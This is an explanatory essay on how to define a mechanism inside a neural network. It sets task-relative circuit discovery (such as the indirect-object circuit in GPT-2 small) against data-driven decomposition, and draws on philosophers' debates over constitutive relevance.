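# Defining a mechanism inside a neural network: by a chosen task or by the training data

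## What it means to look for a mechanism inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by studying its internal parts. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but not the millions or billions of numbers that training fills in. Researchers hope to find mechanisms in those numbers, meaning groups of parts that work together to produce some piece of the network's behaviour. To find them, researchers need a rule for deciding which parts belong together, and they have two quite different ones.

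A bicycle illustrates both. A mechanic who wants to find the braking mechanism can remove one part at a time and check whether the bicycle still brakes. It brakes without the bell but not without the brake lever or the cable, so she lists the lever and the cable. She also has to list the frame, because the bicycle can't brake without it, though she might not think of it as part of the braking mechanism. The procedure works because she knew beforehand that she should test braking.

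Now suppose she wants every mechanism on the bicycle and has no idea what bicycles are for. She can't test for braking, because she doesn't know that bicycles brake. She can still put the bicycle in every situation it meets, remove each part in each situation, and note whether the bicycle then behaves any differently. A page of her notebook might look like this:

| Part | Climbing, day | Coasting, day | Stopping, day | Climbing, night | Stopping, night |
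|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals | matters | – | – | matters | – |
| Chain | matters | – | – | matters | – |
| Brake lever | – | – | matters | – | matters |
| Brake cable | – | – | matters | – | matters |
| Lamp | – | – | – | matters | matters |
| Lamp battery | – | – | – | matters | matters |
| Frame | matters | matters | matters | matters | matters |

Then she groups the parts whose rows match. The pedals go with the chain, the brake lever with the cable, and the lamp with the battery. She does this without having to name pedalling, braking or lighting. The frame matters on every ride, so it is in its own group. The groups depend on which rides the notebook covers. If it had covered only a climb by day and a stop at night, the lamp would have been in the same group as the brakes.

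To take a whole language model apart, we can't start from a list of the tasks it performs, because nobody has one. The model's developers do have its training data, so they can run the model on the data that shaped it. But the parts of a neural network aren't obvious, so we need some background to explain what counts as a part, what it means to remove one, and what it means for the network to behave differently.

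### Weights, activations and rank-one matrices

A neural network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, x is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

Most of the weights are arranged in rectangular grids called weight matrices. A typical layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a weight matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The intermediate lists of numbers are the network's activations, and a neuron is one entry in such a list. Activations change with the input even after training ends and the weights are fixed.

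Today's language models are mostly transformers, whose layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, which transform the activations at each position separately. Even a small transformer has many weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a transformer with four layers, six attention heads per layer, and about 28 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back.

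The simplest weight matrix has rank one. It takes the dot product of the input with a single read direction (multiplying entry by entry, then adding) and scales a single write direction by the resulting number. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and there is nearly always more than one way to write the sum.

Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One way to split it is into these two pieces:

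- A, with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5), which reads the direction (1, 1) and writes along it;
- B, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which reads the direction (1, −1) and writes along that.

Another way is to keep the rows of W apart, so that one piece holds only the top row and the other only the bottom row. Each row of W feeds one neuron, so this is the neuron-by-neuron split. Here is what every piece contributes on four inputs:

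| Input | Output of W | A adds | B adds | Top row adds | Bottom row adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (2, −1) | (3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, −1.5) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |

Both splits add up to W exactly. If the network only receives inputs like the top two, A and B give the simpler account, because each input needs only one of them. If it only receives inputs like the bottom two, the neurons give the simpler account. So the inputs a network receives can favour one way of splitting it over another, even when the weights are the same.

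A mechanism can also span more than one matrix. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) combine all of a network's weights into one long vector and look for mechanisms among the vectors that add up to it. Each of these vectors can have nonzero entries in every layer.

### Removing a part and measuring the difference

Ablation means removing or weakening a part of the network. To ablate a neuron, researchers may set its activation to zero or to its average over some dataset. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test both and warn that zeros, though simpler, can produce activations unlike any the network normally has. To ablate a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, researchers multiply it by a number below 1 (0 removes it entirely) before adding the pieces back together.

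Removing a piece sometimes leaves the network's output unchanged. On the input (1, −1), piece A contributes nothing because the direction it reads is absent. In other cases, a piece does contribute something, but a later ReLU turns the result into zero. Bushnaq and colleagues give both as reasons to think that many of a network's weights are idle on any given input.

An ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers remove attention heads, later parts of the network also partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. Neuroscientists have found a similar problem in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region in the bird's brain disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers.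 Researchers could therefore draw different conclusions about the region depending on whether they silenced it briefly or damaged it permanently.

As for behaving differently, that has to become a number. The plainest choice is squared error: subtract one output from the other, entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. For probabilities, researchers often prefer the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the intact network gives each token a probability p and the ablated network gives it q, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q). Both measures are zero when the outputs agree exactly, but they weigh disagreements differently. Say the intact network has only two candidates for the next word:

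| Intact network | Ablated network | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |

In the bottom row, the ablation makes an unlikely word a hundred times less likely. This barely affects squared error but does affect KL divergence, which Bushnaq and colleagues use to compare their language model with its ablated versions.

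Someone with a task in mind can measure something much narrower. To study whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject, Arora and colleagues look only at the difference between the model's scores for two forms of the verb, such as "is" and "are". An ablation could destroy the model's ability to use French without changing that difference. So the choice of measure partly determines what the mechanism is a mechanism for.

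### Why neurons, heads and layers are poor candidates

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) examines neurons, attention heads and layers in turn and concludes that a network does not naturally divide into any of these parts, although they are the obvious ones to remove because engineers put them there.

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as whether the text is in French. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions (entries in its activations), so the features' directions must overlap.

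*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this is possible with a small example, in which a single number stores two features, each either present (1) or absent (0). The network stores the first minus the second. If only the first is present, the stored number is 1, and applying a ReLU to it recovers the first feature. If only the second is present, the number is −1, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because the stored number is then 0, as it is when both are absent. If the features are independent and each is present in one input in a hundred, both are present in one input in ten thousand. Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart.

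Superposition suggests that a weight matrix may hold more mechanisms than it has rows or columns. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this by splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces that can outnumber both its rows and its columns.

How far large language models rely on superposition is less certain than the literature sometimes suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis in these models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Shi and colleagues note that if two features at right angles each have their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap. Whether features overlap or merely sit at an angle to the neurons, removing a neuron is the wrong way to remove a single feature.

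Attention heads have the same problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a head in a four-layer transformer that serves several functions depending on context, so ablating it would disrupt all of them at once. Conversely, most of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in attention layers are spread across several heads.

Layers are too coarse, and some of what a network represents may span more than one of them. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. It might do so with a handful of neurons that are spread over several layers and also have other functions. A neuron-by-neuron description of that network could be accurate, but it would be needlessly long, and the fact about the sky would not appear in it as a unit.

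Some evidence supports using neurons as the units of analysis. Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. With only about 200 MLP neurons left working, the model kept this behaviour almost perfectly, and without them it lost nearly all of it. Sets of features from sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary) had to be about as large to do as well. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look far worse, partly because they used the MLP's outputs instead of the activations inside it. That choice alone makes the required sets of neurons about a hundred times larger.

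This result corrects the view that neurons are hopeless as a unit of analysis, but it covers only one task at a time. Two hundred neurons can suffice for verb agreement even if every one of them does something unrelated on other text, and a test of verb agreement would never reveal that. Neurons may therefore work well for explaining a chosen task but badly for listing everything the network does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, head or anything else, as a hypothesis to test, which seems right given how mixed the evidence is.

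### No agreed definition

Interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of deep-learning theory, so there is no agreed definition to test these candidates against. Many researchers rely instead on the informal assumptions that activations encode features, that successive layers combine the features in structured circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms a person could at least partly understand.

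Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four ways in which people use the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal account of how some variables inside the network determine others. A looser one covers any study of a network's internals. The other two are social labels, one for the work of a particular research community and one for interpretability research in general.

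Researchers who define a mechanism tend to do so by a chosen task. For Barez and colleagues, a mechanism is an organisation of activations and transformations that together produce "a particular model behaviour", so someone has to choose the behaviour. Philosophers of science also define mechanisms by what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues take no strong view of what a mechanism is. They assume only that a network does not use all of its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise there would be nothing to separate.

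On the task-relative account, parts of a network form a mechanism only relative to a stated task or phenomenon (a behaviour or capacity of the whole system). Researchers find these parts by testing which ones matter to that task or phenomenon. On the data-driven account, researchers can identify a network's mechanisms without naming any task, by looking at when each part is in use across the training distribution (all training inputs, weighted by how often each occurs).

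## How philosophers of science define a mechanism by what it does

Biologists name mechanisms after what they do, such as the mechanism of protein synthesis or of fermentation, and they seldom write about laws. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that mentioned both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that mentioned both "law" and "protein synthesis". Yet for much of the twentieth century, philosophers held that explaining an event means deriving it from a law.

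Bechtel and Abrahamsen show why this doesn't suit biology. When cells burn food, they make at most three molecules of ATP, which stores energy, for each unit of oxygen they use. A biologist would want to know why this holds, even though someone could call it a law. It holds because the main step that forms ATP happens three times in the sequence of reactions that uses up the oxygen. In the 1990s, a group of philosophers called the new mechanists began to work out what such explanations have in common, and they started by trying to define a mechanism.

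### Four definitions

Stuart Glennan gave arguably the first definition in 1996, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). He proposed that a mechanism underlying a behaviour is a complex system whose parts produce that behaviour by interacting "according to direct causal laws". He also wanted the parts to be robust enough that one could in principle remove a part and study its properties elsewhere.

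Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) objected to defining mechanisms by laws. Proteins bind to regions of DNA in regular ways, for example, but biologists have no law that describes how. *Thinking about Mechanisms* instead defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between starting and finishing conditions. Entities are things, such as neurons, and activities are what the things do, such as releasing a chemical.

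One of their examples is the rise in voltage at the end of a nerve fibre. A spreading electrical change repels a positively charged, corkscrew-shaped stretch of a protein in the cell's membrane. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore, and sodium ions flow in. The mechanism ends with more sodium inside the cell and a higher voltage. The cell's activity continues, because the higher voltage helps send a signal to the next cell. Machamer and colleagues call the mechanism's end state a "privileged endpoint". It may be privileged because it is the product scientists set out to understand, or because it is the last stage of what they identify as a single process.

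Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that a fixed start and finish would make mechanisms look more linear than they are, since a mechanism inside a larger one keeps responding to events around it. They defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, the operations of those parts, and their organisation. The heart, for instance, pumps blood because its chambers contract and its valves close in the right order. They add that a mechanism's component parts are those that figure in producing "a phenomenon of interest".

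Other philosophers found these definitions too narrow. They dropped the demand for regularity because some mechanisms work only once, and the demand for a function because others, such as the erosion of a riverbank, serve no end. They also dropped the requirement, rooted in Herbert Simon's work on complex systems, that the parts be separable. Glennan and others ended up with a "minimal mechanism", a definition that many philosophers now accept and that still refers to a phenomenon: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts that act and interact in an organised way and are thereby responsible for the phenomenon.

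### "There is no mechanism of the worm"

Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, as the mechanism of protein synthesis is a mechanism for making proteins. The biologist Stuart Kauffman had already stated this principle in 1971, and philosophers sometimes call it Glennan's Law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a truism, but one with consequences, because the phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundaries. The mechanism consists of whatever parts are relevant to the phenomenon, regardless of the object's visible edges. If scientists choose another phenomenon, they will generally divide the same object differently. An object that isn't doing anything, such as a jigsaw puzzle, is not a mechanism, even if its pieces fit together.

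Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, make the point most forcefully. Their example is *C. elegans*, a roundworm that backs away when touched on the head. Neuroscientists know all of its neurons and how they connect to each other and to the muscles. Touch-sensitive neurons called ALML and ALMR turn the pressure into an electrical signal. The signal travels through other neurons to the motor neurons, which make the muscles contract, and the worm reverses.

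So there is a mechanism by which the worm backs away from a touch. But "There is no mechanism of the worm", they write, or of its central nervous system. This is a conceptual claim rather than an experimental finding. They compare the worm to a stopped clock, which has parts only because we imagine it running and then work out which parts are relevant to that. If they are right, a question about the mechanisms of a language model is incomplete unless it mentions something the model does.

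Under Glennan's Law, a mechanism needs a phenomenon, but nobody has to have noticed it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observe that many mechanisms were operating long before scientists discovered them. Worms, for example, presumably backed away from touches before biologists existed. The law therefore leaves open whether the phenomenon has to be a task, meaning a behaviour that an investigator has singled out. But investigators must decide which behaviour to watch before they can carry out the new mechanists' experiments.

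### Testing whether a part belongs

Some of the worm's parts contribute to its retreat and others don't. Constitutive relevance is the relation between a phenomenon and the parts that belong to its mechanism, and Carl Craver proposed a test for it in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He called the test mutual manipulability. For a single touch neuron and the worm's retreat, it has three conditions:

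- The neuron is part of the worm.
- Some change to the neuron's firing changes the worm's retreat.
- Some change to the worm's retreat changes the neuron's firing.

Craver based these conditions on three kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already do. They can inhibit a part, for instance by destroying the neuron, and see whether the worm still retreats. They can stimulate the neuron with an electric current and see whether the worm retreats without being touched. They can also tap the worm's head to set off the whole behaviour and record whether the neuron fires.

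The mechanic who takes parts off a bicycle does only the inhibiting, and so does a researcher who only ablates parts of a neural network. "Remove it and check" therefore simplifies the philosophers' view by leaving out an experiment that would have helped the mechanic. She couldn't tell the frame from the brake cable by removing parts, but when she squeezes the brake lever, the cable moves and the frame stays as it was. Craver made a similar distinction for people who complete a word from its first few letters. They need a beating heart to do it, but he counted the heart as a background condition rather than part of the mechanism.

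Experimenters who trigger a behaviour and record from the parts can also be misled if they don't then intervene on the parts. For example, blood flow in the brain increases when people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver excluded this change from the mechanism because people could still perform the task if an experimenter prevented the increase.

### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Critics soon attacked the condition that changing the whole must change the part. Craver required each change to be an ideal intervention, a notion he took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention tests whether one thing causes another by changing the supposed cause without affecting the supposed effect by any other route. For example, to test whether barometer readings cause storms, an experimenter has to move the needle by hand. Lowering the air pressure would also move the needle, but it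 could affect the weather directly.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to see what happens to its parts. The worm's retreat consists of neurons firing, muscles contracting and so on, so any change to the retreat is also a change to at least one of these.

Suppose a scientist does something to the worm that changes both its retreat and the firing of a touch neuron. The critics considered three explanations:

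- Her action changes the retreat, which changes the neuron's firing. In that case, a whole has caused a change in its own part.
- Her action changes the neuron's firing, which changes the retreat. In that case, a part has caused a change in the whole that contains it.
- Her action changes the retreat and the neuron's firing by separate routes. In that case, it isn't an ideal intervention.

Craver and his critics agree that wholes and parts don't cause changes in each other, because a cause has to be separate from its effect. As the philosopher David Lewis pointed out, speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause you to speak the first half of it. The scientist's action must therefore have changed the retreat and the neuron by separate routes. Philosophers call such an action "fat-handed", and Woodward's original definition doesn't allow it. Baumgartner and Gebharter concluded that Craver had two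 unwelcome options: to accept that no part is ever constitutively relevant to anything, or to accept that constitution is a form of causation.

Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, identifies the claims in Craver's book that are hard to combine: scientists establish constitutive relevance by experiments that connect a whole with its parts, those experiments are interventions, and wholes and parts don't cause changes in each other. All are attractive, but Prychitko found no existing account that was consistent with all of them.

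The objection doesn't affect every experiment. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, notes that Baumgartner and Gebharter question only interventions on the whole, and allow that scientists may be able to intervene on parts. Removing or stimulating the touch neuron is therefore still legitimate. The objection casts doubt on experiments in which the scientist taps the worm's head and records from the neuron, the same kind that distinguished the brake cable from the frame.

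*Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (Krickel, 2018) describes several proposed solutions. Bert Leuridan accepted that constitutive relevance is a special kind of causation. Woodward loosened his definition of an intervention, so that intervening on something may also change whatever that thing non-causally depends on. This makes it possible to intervene on wholes, but constitution then counts as causation again. Krickel instead divides the phenomenon into stages in time and looks for causal relations between the parts and those stages.

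### Placing the part between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues also divide the phenomenon in time. They redescribe the worm's retreat as a process that begins with an input, the tap on the head, and ends with an output, the backward movement. A scientist who taps the worm intervenes on the input. The tap happens before the neuron fires and doesn't contain the firing as a part, so it can cause the firing in the ordinary way. On this reading, the three experiments look like this:

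| Experiment | What the scientist does | What she measures | Result she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part | Silences the touch neuron, then taps the worm's head | The worm's movement | The worm doesn't retreat, or retreats differently |
| Stimulate the part | Feeds current into the neuron | The worm's movement | The worm retreats |
| Set off the behaviour | Taps the worm's head | The neuron's firing and the worm's movement | The neuron fires and the worm retreats |

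She also needs the neuron to do the same thing in each experiment. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, but she stimulates it with a steady train of 80 pulses per second. If the worm then turns, she hasn't shown that the bursts would make it turn. The amount of activity matters too. Brushing the worm's head makes the touch neuron fire faster, but never fast enough to kill the neuron, as extreme stimulation can.

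Craver and colleagues call this combination "matched interlevel experiments". They argue that a part that passes them lies causally between the input and the output. The tap affects the neuron, which affects the worm's movement. They hold that constitutive relevance is this causal betweenness.

They don't claim that every relevant part will pass the test. Their counterexample is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in which the pedals' axle turns. Pedalling can't move the bicycle without it, so they count it as part of the mechanism that turns pedalling into forward motion. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and changing the bracket's shape can't drive the bicycle along a flat road. Parts with backups can also fail the test. For example, removing one kidney may make no difference if the other takes over.

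### What the critics still dispute

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, argue that Craver and his co-authors have abandoned the original aims of the test. The 2007 version was supposed to establish that constitution differs from causation. If the phenomenon is now the relation between a tap and a retreat, a scientist who taps the worm only supplies the phenomenon's input and doesn't change the phenomenon itself. To change the relation, she would have to do something like rewire the worm's brain, which the new experiments don't involve. They uncover an ordinary chain of causes. Their objection seems correct, but it matters mainly to philosophers who want constitution to be a separate kind of explanation. A biologist who wants to know whether a neuron belongs to a mechanism can accept the objection without losing much.

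A bigger practical problem is that the new test can add parts to the list but never remove any, because even a relevant part can fail it. Some philosophers of mind have used the test to argue that tools outside the body, including a wearable device that displays holograms of proteins, can be parts of a person's thinking. Baumgartner and Casini point out that the test could never count against such a claim.

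Craver and colleagues say the 2007 test was never meant to settle every case. On their reading, a part is irrelevant if it fails the test in both directions, and its status is undecided if it fails in only one. But Craver excluded blood flow even though it fails in only one direction. Performing the task changes blood flow, but preventing that change doesn't affect performance.

Baumgartner and Casini also ask what "causally between" means. If it means that a path of causes leads from the input to the part and from the part to the output, the new test has more conditions than it needs. Tapping the worm and recording from the neuron establishes the link from the input, and either inhibiting or stimulating the neuron establishes the link to the output. The neuron's activity does not need to match.

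It could instead mean that influence really passes from the input through the part to the output. A path of causes doesn't guarantee this. The drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and in their example, testosterone below a certain level makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, it won't make hair grow, even though each link in the path is real.

The matching requirement seems designed for such cases, but Baumgartner and Casini construct one that it doesn't catch. Their imaginary system has a part and a bypass, which is a second route from the input to the output. How the system works depends on which of three background conditions it is in:

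| Background condition | Does the input affect the part? | Does the part affect the output? | Experiment that gives the required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the part is active anyway | Yes, together with the bypass | Inhibiting the part |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the part |
| 3 | Yes | No, only the bypass does | Setting off the behaviour |

The input affects the part only under conditions in which the part does not affect the output, so the input never influences the output through the part. Yet a scientist who happened to run each experiment under a different condition would conclude that the part belonged to the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini's remedy is to keep the background conditions constant, block the bypass, and check whether changing the input still changes the output. Their example therefore shows a real gap in the test, but a careful experimenter can close it.

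The bottom bracket is a harder case because pedalling has no effect on it, so it isn't causally between pedalling and moving in either sense. Craver and colleagues could broaden their definition to include the stable conditions a process depends on, but then gravity and a moderate temperature would also be parts of the mechanism. They could exclude gravity by pointing out that the bracket is part of the bicycle and gravity isn't. But they redefined the phenomenon as a relation between input and output partly to avoid needing a whole object with parts.

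### Common ground

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, which uses the obstacle to mutual manipulability to define constitution. Nobody can change the worm's retreat without also changing some of its parts. So they look for a set of parts, with no superfluous members, such that anything that changes the retreat also changes at least one of those parts. If this remains true however many further causes scientists consider, those parts are constituents of the retreat. Scientists can never check every possible cause, but their confidence can grow as they try to find an exception and fail. On this theory, the bottom bracket is not part of the mechanism that moves the bicycle, because it shares no causes with the movement.

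Kistler criticizes both sides. He argues that a related proposal by Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel doesn't work for mechanisms whose parts act one after another or in parallel. He also argues against Craver and colleagues that if constitution is only causal betweenness, there are no wholes with parts at different levels, just chains of causes at the most basic level. He proposes that scientists build a separate causal model for each candidate part and then merge the models, using what they know about where and when each part acts.

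But all these accounts start with a phenomenon, in this case the worm backing away. Craver and colleagues need a tap and a retreat before they can look for what lies between them. Baumgartner and Casini need the retreat before they can ask what else its causes change, and Kistler's separate models each connect a part with the same behaviour. Because they share this starting point, their agreement isn't independent evidence for Glennan's Law, and neither side offers a way to test whether a part belongs to a mechanism without first stating what the mechanism is for. For example, their theories let them argue about whether the bottom bracket belongs to the mechanism that turns pedalling into motion, but not about whether it belongs to the mechanism of the bicycle.

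## Testing a network one task at a time, and why that cannot cover the whole

Most interpretability researchers look for mechanisms much as the new mechanists would expect. They choose something a network does, search for the parts responsible, and call those parts a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in a survey called *Unboxing the Black Box*, define circuits as the smallest subgraphs of a network that perform "a given task". Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the routine that several earlier studies had followed:

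1. Choose a behaviour, collect prompts that bring it out, and choose a score for how well the model does it.
2. Decide how finely to divide the network (into attention heads, say, or neurons) and map the connections between the pieces.
3. Disable one piece or connection after another, and discard those that the score doesn't depend on.

In the third step, researchers often use patching, which means replacing an activation with the value it had on a different prompt. They choose this second prompt to resemble the original but not call for the behaviour.

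### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

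Their score was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its output with its average over contrasting sentences built from the same template. These sentences use three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", so they have no single right answer. Replacing the output with zeros had given noisy results. An average over the original sentences would have preserved whatever they have in common, including the fact that one name appears twice. Averaging over the contrasting sentences removes that repetition while keeping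 the grammar.

They then worked backwards from the output, looking for the heads that affected the answer directly, then for the heads that affected those. They concluded that the model carries out a short procedure with three main classes of head:

- Duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns later heads away from "John".
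- Name mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. Of the other classes, two help detect the repetition, one works against the right answer, and one consists of backups. Wang and colleagues also counted combinations of a head and a position in the sentence, since a head may matter at one word and not at another. The circuit uses 1.1% of these combinations.

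The circuit contains only attention heads because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running. Removing any one MLP except the first did little harm, but the model failed when they removed all the MLPs after the first. So the circuit describes what the heads do when the MLPs are intact, and it leaves out a part of the network that the model needs for the task.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, all using the average logit difference.

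To test faithfulness, they disabled every head outside the circuit and compared the score with the whole model's. The score fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original score.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out heads that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Either circuit alone would pass the faithfulness test, but a full explanation should include both. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compares their scores. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the scores should stay close whichever heads are removed.

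Checking every possible set of heads would take too long, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. When they removed random sets or whole classes, the scores stayed close. But when they built up a set one head at a time to widen the gap between the scores, the gap reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original score. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what they had in common.

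To test minimality, they checked that each head in the circuit affects the score, at least when some other heads have been removed. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, though some by little more.

They also ran the tests on a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete, but both circuits failed about equally badly under the most demanding search. The evidence for the full circuit is therefore good but depends on the milder tests.

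### Automating the search

Wang and colleagues did much of this work by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing each connection's value in turn with its value on a contrasting prompt. If the replacement increases the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

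One test of ACDC used a behaviour that other researchers had already studied by hand. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, and the earlier researchers had found all 68.

Many researchers in 2026 use a faster method called EAP-IG. For each connection, they take the difference between what it carries on the original prompt and on the contrasting one, and multiply it by an estimate of how steeply the score depends on it. This gives them approximate effects for all the connections together, without a separate run of the model for each. They also usually measure faithfulness on a scale:

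faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline score) ÷ (whole model's score − baseline score)

The baseline is the model's score when all its activations are set to their values from the contrasting prompt. If the whole model scores 3.5, the baseline is 0.5 and the circuit scores 3.0, then faithfulness is (3.0 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5), or 83%. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the difference between animate and inanimate things, keeps the smallest circuit it finds with a faithfulness of at least 85%, so the circuit in this example would just miss the cutoff. The study covers GPT-2 small and three newer models with three to four billion parameters.

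Researchers have also reduced the work that each new behaviour requires. In *MechRL* (2026), a reinforcement-learning agent learns to remove connections from a model. After training on twelve behaviours, it found faithful circuits for other behaviours without a fresh search. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, with no contrasting prompts. They must still choose which output to trace back from, such as the correct name.

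### What the method does well

Circuit discovery addresses a definite question, and other people can check the result. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, disable the same heads and measure the same score. A claim about a circuit can also turn out to be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues themselves found the sets of heads that their circuit doesn't account for.

A circuit can also yield predictions. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the right name in an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the last sentence. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John, the name already repeated, once more had no such effect. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the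 circuit explains why only the extra mention of Mary causes errors.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later retested a version of the circuit on new prompts and found that it gave the same answer as the whole model 99% of the time. They also used a benchmark of small artificial models whose mechanisms are already known, which lets researchers check what the method finds against the right answer. In ten of these models, the known circuit gave the same answer as the whole model 97% to 100% of the time.

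Defining a mechanism by starting from one task seems reasonable for someone who wants to know how a model does that task.

### Nobody has the list

The routine works less well for someone who wants to find every mechanism in GPT-2 small, because it can only lead to mechanisms for behaviours that a researcher has already noticed. Researchers chose the indirect-object task partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for instance, uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. That is a good reason to study a task first, but a model may do many things that are hard to score or that no one has named.

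Conmy and colleagues noted that some researchers had worked out how a small model handles every input in its training distribution. They considered doing the same for language models "currently intractable", which is why researchers had turned to individual tasks. Two years later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found that most research still dealt only with fragments of a network.

Researchers could try to avoid a list of tasks by choosing one enormous task, such as predicting the next token of any text. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define a task as a set of inputs, which allows this, but they warn that circuit discovery may then identify the entire model as important. Similarly, if the bicycle mechanic tested whether a bicycle could complete a long ride at night, she would list the pedals, brakes, lamp and frame without learning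 which of them go together.

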